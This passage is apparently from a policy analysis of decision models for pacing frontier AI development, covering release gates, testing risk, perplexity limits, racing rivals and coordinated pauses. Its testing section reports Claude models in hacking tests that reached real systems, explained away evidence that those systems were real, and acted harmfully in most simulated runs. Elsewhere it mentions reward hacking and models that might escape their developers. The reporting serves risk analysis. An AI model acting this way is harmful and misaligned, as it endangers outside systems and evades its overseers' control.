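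## What if development does not follow the stages in the model?

The three-stage tree assumes that an AI model goes through training, internal deployment and release in that order, and changes only when it passes a gate. Real development often departs from this. Adding a branch to the tree fixes some of the resulting errors, but others need a different kind of decision model.

### Harm before the release gate

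The worked example assigns a risk to training, internal deployment and release, but not to testing. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models involved was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so no release gate would have applied to it. OpenAI had left off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which made the test riskier than ordinary use.

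Anthropic assessed four similar incidents in September. In each, a Claude model was given a hacking exercise and told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models gained access to real outside systems. All four incidents happened during Anthropic's regular pre-release tests. The company found that its models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and its earlier audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

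One of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. A decision tree normally assumes that whoever decides at the next square knows what happened at the last circle. Anthropic made decisions for seven months without knowing about the incident.

To correct the tree, the analyst adds a testing stage between training and internal deployment. Suppose testing has a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe. Reaching the internal deployment gate is worth 37.2, so testing is worth

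0.995 × 37.2 − 0.005 × 2,000 = 27.0,

and the value of training falls from 14.04 to 6.9. If the risk were 1 percent, training would be worth −0.2 and the company should not start. (The 2026 incidents did far less damage than the catastrophe in the example, so these figures only illustrate the method.)

Running a test can also add more risk than its information is worth. The test that flagged 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones was worth 5.08. If running it had more than about a 0.25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the company should find a safer way to run it or do without it.

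The risk also depends on which model the company is testing. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises as a real simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

### Capability gains after a gate

A company at a gate approves a particular model with particular tools. It can later train the model further, let it reason longer about each task, or connect it to new software. Any of these changes can make the model more capable without another pretraining run.

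These gains can be large. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training and reasoning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

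An AI system's capabilities also depend on the software around the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with a basic set-up and for agents with optimised tools and prompts. A company that tests only the basic set-up may approve a weaker system than the one its customers will build.

In the tree, an upgrade is a loop, because it takes a released model back to the release decision. Suppose the company makes three upgrades after release. Each adds 10 to the benefit if it goes well and has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, so each is worth

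0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1.

A company that reviewed the upgrades would reject all three. If it makes them without review, the value of release falls from 58 to about 28.6, and training is worth −4.5. In that case, the company should not have started the project, even though every number in the original tree was correct.

An analyst can draw a few upgrades as extra branches. But ten upgrades that the company may accept or reject give 1,024 paths, and a product that the company keeps improving has no last upgrade to work backwards from.

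### Models that help build their successors

Fortune (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the use of AI models to design and build more capable ones with little human intervention. Some people hope that this will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that AI's abilities will improve faster than its alignment. OpenAI says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development over the next few years.

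Pachocki also thinks progress could jump before AI can do all of the research. He argues that if models became very good at inventing pretraining methods, a rush of advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A gate that applied only once AI research was fully automated could therefore come too late.

The tree omits this effect because internal deployment has value in it only as a step towards releasing the same model. Suppose the company will build a second model with the same costs and payoffs. If the first model has no part in the research, the second project is worth 14.04. If the first model speeds up capability research, the second model's chance of successful training might rise from 70 to 80 percent, and its release risk from 2 to 3 percent because people understand it less well. The second project is then worth 2.6. If the first model works on safety instead and halves the second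 model's release risk, the second project is worth 27.3.

So internal deployment of the first model can lose the company 11.4 or gain it 13.2 on the next project, depending on what staff use the model for. Anthropic's 14-day wait separates the same two uses. An analyst can do the same by treating each use as a separate action with its own probabilities for the successor.

### A limit that stops measuring danger

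A gate needs a measurement that determines when it applies, and a measurement that works at first can later stop working. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, used a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, as Caputo describes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less computing than the threshold, so it would have missed them.

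In November 2026 Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

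That uncertainty is a reason to set limits based on a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. A company can't write a test for an ability that nobody has foreseen, but it can still measure loss. Tests of ability also become less useful as models approach the maximum score, as GPT-4 did on many tests used for GPT-3. Supporters say that a single number would make commitments easier to compare and enforce (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). But the proposal names no one to verify that a developer has met the conditions, and it sets no first limit or date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

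Comparing companies would be difficult because OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which other companies don't have. A model trained on different data could also do badly on that code while being just as capable. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. If it is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the remaining gap, but if it is 0.30, the same step removes only 13 percent. Pachocki acknowledges both problems.

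Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. Because loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A developer could, for example, report the loss on a text that its model predicts badly.

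He also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger recent models do better on its automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better: Haiku 5.5 scores 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scores 2.67. This suggests a stronger base model may help, but Kaplan notes that models' awareness of being tested complicates these results.

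His objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", so the two may be closer than they appear. Kaplan would combine scores for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors who work inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor.

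In the tree, when developers work around a limit, the risk of the models that pass it changes. Suppose safe models have a release risk of 0.5 percent and dangerous ones 8 percent, as before. If 10 percent of the models within the limit are dangerous, their average risk is 1.25 percent and release is worth about 74. If developers respond to the limit by relying on reinforcement learning and the dangerous share rises to 60 percent, the average risk is 5 percent and release is worth −5. Because this risk depends on how developers react to the limit, an analyst can't simply copy it from earlier models.

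### Tracking a state instead of a stage

A Markov decision process replaces the numbered gate with a state, a description of everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. For frontier AI, the state might include the model's capability, the strength of the safeguards, who has access and whether researchers use the model to build its successor. The value of a state *s* is

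V(s) = max over *a* of [R(s, a) + β × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)],

where R(s, a) is the immediate payoff of action *a*, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′, and β is the weight on payoffs one period later. This is the staged recursion with states in place of gates. States can repeat, so loops are no problem. The analyst starts with a guess for every value and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

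Suppose a company earns 4 a quarter from a basic model or 12 from an advanced one. The basic model is harmless. The advanced model has a 0.5 percent chance per quarter of causing a catastrophe if its safeguards are weak and 0.1 percent if they are strong. A catastrophe costs 2,000 and ends the process. Each quarter, the company can leave things as they are, spend 3 to make weak safeguards strong by the next quarter, or have the advanced model ready by then. Once the advanced model is in use, new tools and training make strong safeguards weak again in one quarter out of five. With β at 0.9, the solution is:

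| Model | Safeguards | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Weak | Strengthen the safeguards | 71.1 |
| Basic | Strong | Move to the advanced model | 77.8 |
| Advanced | Strong | Leave things as they are | 82.0 |
| Advanced | Weak | Strengthen the safeguards | 72.5 |

The company should strengthen its safeguards before moving to the advanced model, and repair them whenever an upgrade weakens them. If the risk with weak safeguards were below about 0.4 percent, it should instead move to the advanced model before strengthening them. A fixed list of stages would have set the order in advance, without this calculation.

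This approach needs far more information than the three-stage tree, which used five probabilities. Ten levels of capability, five of safeguards, three of access and a yes-or-no entry for research use make 300 states. With three actions available in each state, the analyst needs 900 sets of probabilities. Leaving something out of the state can make the answer wrong, because the equation assumes that the past matters only through the present state. The company may also not know which state it is in, which is the problem that Bostrom's testing policy addresses.

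Jackson and colleagues doubt that current risk models can handle many interacting variables, let alone revise their probabilities as conditions change. Bayesian networks, which record how some variables depend on others, can update an estimate when new evidence arrives. But a yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

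The effect of a model on its successor is especially hard to estimate. METR's staff spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unprecedented access to internal data. According to METR's report, reposted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to combine the evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative. An outside analyst without that access would have even less evidence.

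### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

A regulator may need less information. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a cap on how much a company can scale up a technology in each period. Unlike a hazard ceiling, which limits the danger itself, this cap limits growth and is revised as evidence arrives.

In the model, people learn about a technology in two ways. Learning by doing comes from scaling it up, which can't be undone but can reveal dangers that were invisible at a smaller scale. Learning by waiting comes from spending time at a given scale, which delays the benefits. The two can also interact, for example when a side effect appears only after enough use and enough time.

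For example, suppose a regulator can allow a technology at level 0, 1 or 2 for each of two years. There is a 70 percent chance that it is good, in which case each level brings society 10 a year, and a 30 percent chance that it is bad and each level costs 30 a year. A company can raise the level but not lower it. Going straight to level 2 is worth −8. If a year at level 1 reveals whether the technology is good, the company can start there and move up only after good news, which is worth

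0.7 × (10 + 20) − 0.3 × (30 + 30) = 3.

The cap for the first year should therefore be 1. If waiting alone would show whether the technology is good, the cap should be 0, because waiting and then going to level 2 only if it is good is worth 14.

A company that bears only a third of the harm would prefer to go straight to level 2, which is worth 16 to it, over the gradual plan, which is worth 15. The cap prevents this. Below the cap, the company can still choose to go more slowly if it knows something the regulator doesn't. If it knew from the start whether the technology was good, it would stay at 0 when the technology was bad, and society's expected payoff would rise from 3 to 21.

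Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem generalises this. The regulator works out the path it would choose using only its own evidence and makes that path the cap. No other rule, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case result across everything the company might privately know and every preference for risk the model allows. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than its own plan. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, society also benefits whenever the company chooses to go slower than the cap.

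The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to the rule. A company might change its behaviour to influence later rules, or a regulator might lose its reason to carry out an old threat once the technology has spread. If the technology has a finite number of levels, then among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a clear reason to replace. The regulator uses the same method to update the cap as the evidence changes.

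These results depend on strong assumptions. They require that the technology is either good or bad and that scaling it up is irreversible. They also require that the company gains when society gains and loses when society loses, though it may put less weight on harm, and that it knows at least as much as the regulator. The model leaves out safety work at first, but an extension includes it by letting a bad technology become good over time, which happens more slowly at larger scales.

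A regulator can use this rule without knowing what the company knows or exactly what it wants, but the regulator needs its own probabilities and payoffs, a way to enforce the cap, and a measure of the technology's level. For frontier AI, measuring that level raises the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan again.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judged in June 2026 that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The break-ins that companies have disclosed since July are new evidence that could justify a lower cap under the paper's rule.

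### The case for simple gates

Simple gates are easier for outsiders to check. Caputo notes that limits on training computation had this advantage, because large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, both of which regulators can track. A limit on the rate of progress requires continuous records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to capability research. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

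A simply worded gate can still depend on a judgement that outsiders can't check. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic's 14-day rule, because Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work.

Gates also commit people in advance. An adaptive rule lets a company argue for faster progress every time evidence arrives, and the evidence may be ambiguous. In the speed-limit example where people learn only through use, the company and the regulator might mistake bad evidence for good and move to level 2. If they do so in more than a third of the cases where the technology is bad, the adaptive limit is worth less than a ban, which doesn't depend on how they read the evidence.

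A company can keep fixed gates but tie them to events instead of stages. It could require a new review before it first tests a model with powerful tools, before staff use the model to build a successor, and after any upgrade that raises the model's scores by a stated amount. The list of events should be short, because each one added can also stop a safe model. With five independent measures that each give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a safe model has a 23 percent chance of setting off at least one.

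## How do rival developers change the choice?

In the analysis so far, stopping has been worth 0 because nothing more happens once the company stops. If a rival is about to release a similar model, stopping is worth less than 0, because the company earns nothing but still faces the danger from the rival's model. A release that a lone developer should reject can then look better than stopping.

### The worked example with a rival

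At a release risk of 6 percent, releasing is worth −26, so a lone developer that can only release or stop should stop. Now suppose a rival plans to release a similar model with a risk of 4 percent. Releasing at that risk is worth 16 to the rival, so it has reason to go ahead. If the company stops, it faces an expected loss of 0.04 × 2,000 from the rival's release, so stopping is worth −80. If the company's release leads the rival to give up its own, the company gets −26 instead.

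But the rival may release anyway. The chance that at least one of the two models causes a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or about 9.8 percent. If the company collects its benefit before the rival's model does any damage, releasing is worth

0.94 × 100 − 0.0976 × 2,000 = −101.

Releasing therefore beats stopping only if the chance of displacing the rival is above about 28 percent.

| The company | The rival | Value to the company |
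|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0 |
| Stops | Releases at 4% risk | −80 |
| Releases at 6% risk | Gives up its release | −26 |
| Releases at 6% risk | Releases at 4% risk | −101 |
| Pauses, then releases at 3% risk | Releases at 4% risk | −50 |

The last row adds the usual pause, which halves the risk and cuts the benefit to 90. Pausing beats stopping even though the rival gets to market first, as long as the late release still brings a benefit of at least about 59. Releasing at once beats pausing only if the chance of displacement is above 68 percent. A rival can therefore make stopping the worse choice even when pausing before release is still better than releasing at once.

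These figures assume that the company knows the rival's plans and risk, that the two models fail independently, and that a second product on the market takes no customers from the first. If sharing the market cut the benefit to 50, the company would prefer releasing to stopping only if the chance of displacement were at least 56 percent.

The table also includes only the company's own benefit. If the public would gain 100 from the rival's model, letting the rival go ahead is worth 16 to the public, while displacing it is worth −26 because the company would be replacing a 4 percent risk with a 6 percent risk. Displacing a rival with a similar product helps the public only if the company's own model is safer, and competing companies can't all be right if each believes its own model is the safer one.

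### Would the others really continue?

"If we stop, others will continue" is a claim about how soon a rival would reach the same point and whether the company's choice would change what the rival does.

Among American companies, the first part is plausible. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei puts the leading ones only a few months apart, and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

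How far Chinese developers trail American ones depends partly on what the American ones do, because Chinese developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by the think tank IFP that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which should put them 13 months ahead. Distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, closes about half of that lead, which fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail by seven months on average. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

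Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* makes a similar assumption. A follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its early progress from the spread of the leader's methods, but that help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that has halted. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures suggest that the United States could pause for some months without losing its lead, but not for several years.

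Using its model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this slightly too low. Other research and development continues during the delay, so the small figure is weak evidence that rivals would make a real halt pointless. The estimate also excludes any benefit from moving more than 100 additional Anthropic employees to safety work, which could lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day.

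The 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research may matter more. If Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both waits would add far less time than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

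### When one company's restraint spreads

A pause can also change what rivals do. If it follows a discovery, as OpenAI's did in August 2026, competitors learn of a danger that their own models may share. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival in the worked example halves its own risk in response to the company stopping. Stopping is then worth −72 instead of −80, and releasing is better only if the chance of displacement is above 39 percent. If there were more than about a two-thirds chance that the rival would stop too, stopping would be better than releasing even if displacement were certain.

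Amodei thinks good practices spread through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this a cool dynamic but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to please Anthropic. thezvi also objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race, and argues that it could set an example from second place.

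The response to Amodei's September essay gives some support to both views. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk reacted favourably, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. But a company gives up much less by expressing support than by delaying a model. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would help it stay ahead.

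In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals respond to a company's restraint even if they learn nothing from it. When three companies race at full speed, the risk of catastrophe is Gan's usual 75 percent. If one of them almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, because each is already more likely to win. The risk falls to 57 percent. It would fall to 6 percent if the same limit bound all three, so one company's restraint achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

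### Why companies race

In the worked example, each company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If both companies faced a 6 percent risk, each should stop if it expected the other to stop. If it expected the other to release, it should release too, provided it had more than a 17 percent chance of displacing its rival. The example is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes this.

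Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when such expectations matter. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* (between 0 and 1). Whenever the stronger company's capability is above the threshold, there is a chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

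Let *h* be the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous racing is from the threshold onwards. Starting level at the threshold, the companies can keep pace with it together if

h ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β),

where the right-hand side is the extra growth in profit they would both get from racing. A race can last if

h ≤ (1 − g) × α,

where the right-hand side is the growth a company gives up by slowing down alone. If *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 lasting joint restraint is impossible, and above 1 a permanent race is. Between them, both are possible, and each company may race only because it expects the other to. "Others will continue" can then be true because everyone believes it.

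Restraint is harder to maintain if companies can't see each other's progress. Developers often keep their best systems internal for months, and a company that breaks an understanding to hold back can use that time to build a lead. For hazards in the middle range, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. An outside evaluator who reports on internal systems could therefore help prevent a race, even without the power to stop one. The model's main weakness is its assumption that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. It also assumes that they care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they cared about other people's losses too, restraint would be easier to maintain.

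Gan asks how much faster companies race than they would under a common rule. In the three-company model, each company chooses a fixed share of computing power for capability research, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them ends the prospects of all three. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the companies would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, which just makes up for receiving the profits later. A racing company demands a reduction of

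0.0025 + 0.005 + 0.075 = 0.0825,

or 33 times as much. The 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the 0.075 because a month's delay helps its rivals win the prize. Racing takes 18 months, while the common rule would stretch development to 69 months.

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed the scenario assumes, so the 0.075 does not measure how competitive the companies are. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing company's requirement falls to about seven times that of the common rule. The common rule slows research almost to nothing. If it could delay development by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only from 75 to 47 percent.

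The number of companies also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of building human-level AI first, and safety, which slows them down. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, companies race even though the expected value of succeeding is negative, much as the company in the worked example might choose −26 to avoid −80. In the model, mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can each help in some circumstances. But mergers would also leave fewer people in control of a powerful technology, which is a separate danger.

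Governments may be more willing than companies to stop, because they would lose more than profits in a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between safety and racing. The leading state pauses if it is likely to win and fears catastrophe enough. Both race if each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a system of coordinated pausing in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who also pause related work. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. The proposal has four versions:

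1. Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree in advance on the conditions for pausing.
3. Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and pause.

The second version raises the clearest antitrust problem, because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law. Gan notes that US guidance calls for weighing the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, and that a standard for the pace of research differs from an agreement on prices. Those points may help the companies defend an agreement, but they don't exempt it from antitrust law. A legal requirement avoids the problem most directly, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves.

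In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It falls well short of any of these versions, with no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if the accord led companies to raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would also race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

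According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's September essay called for democratic governments and the industry to jointly manage the pace of AI development, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider OpenAI's idea of shared limits on pre-training perplexity worthwhile but weaker than other methods. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that.

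The AI Futures Project published a plan in July that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and resume five years later. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines whether a pause of this kind could last. Two countries stop advancing their capabilities and pay to monitor each other. The agreement holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster. After two years, the country that is behind would need only 5.7 months to reach the frozen frontier, instead of 12. In the main example, the agreement becomes too expensive to enforce after 18.9 months, well short of the planned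 five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this only to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The payoffs and costs are invented, but the mechanism gives negotiators a reason to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

A country that slows down without an agreement can raise global risk. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader's companies makes the leader's models safer, but most of the delay comes near the end of the race, when models are very capable and the follower can catch up.

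### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival will always refuse.

One argument for such conditions is that a company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't put it at too great a disadvantage. The conditions may also deter rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can sustain restraint because each would start racing if the other did. But a threat works only if rivals know what would trigger it, and OpenAI decides for itself when its condition has been met. If two companies have such conditions, one mistaken judgement could lead each to relax its commitments in response to the other.

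A rival's carelessness also barely reduces the value of a company's own safeguards when each model is dangerous on its own. Suppose the company can release at a 4 percent risk for a benefit of 100, or use stronger safeguards to release at a 2 percent risk for a benefit of 90. Without a rival, the safeguards improve the expected payoff by 32. If a rival has already released a model with a 4 percent risk, the improvement is still 31. Dropping the safeguards would then raise the total risk from the two models from 5.9 to 7.8 percent, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

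The clause makes more sense for misuse, because a company prevents much less harm by refusing to help criminals who can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. It makes little sense for a model that might escape or act against its developers' wishes, because a second such model adds to the danger of the first. OpenAI could revise the clause to allow relaxation only for misuse safeguards, and only where the rival's model already offers the same dangerous help.
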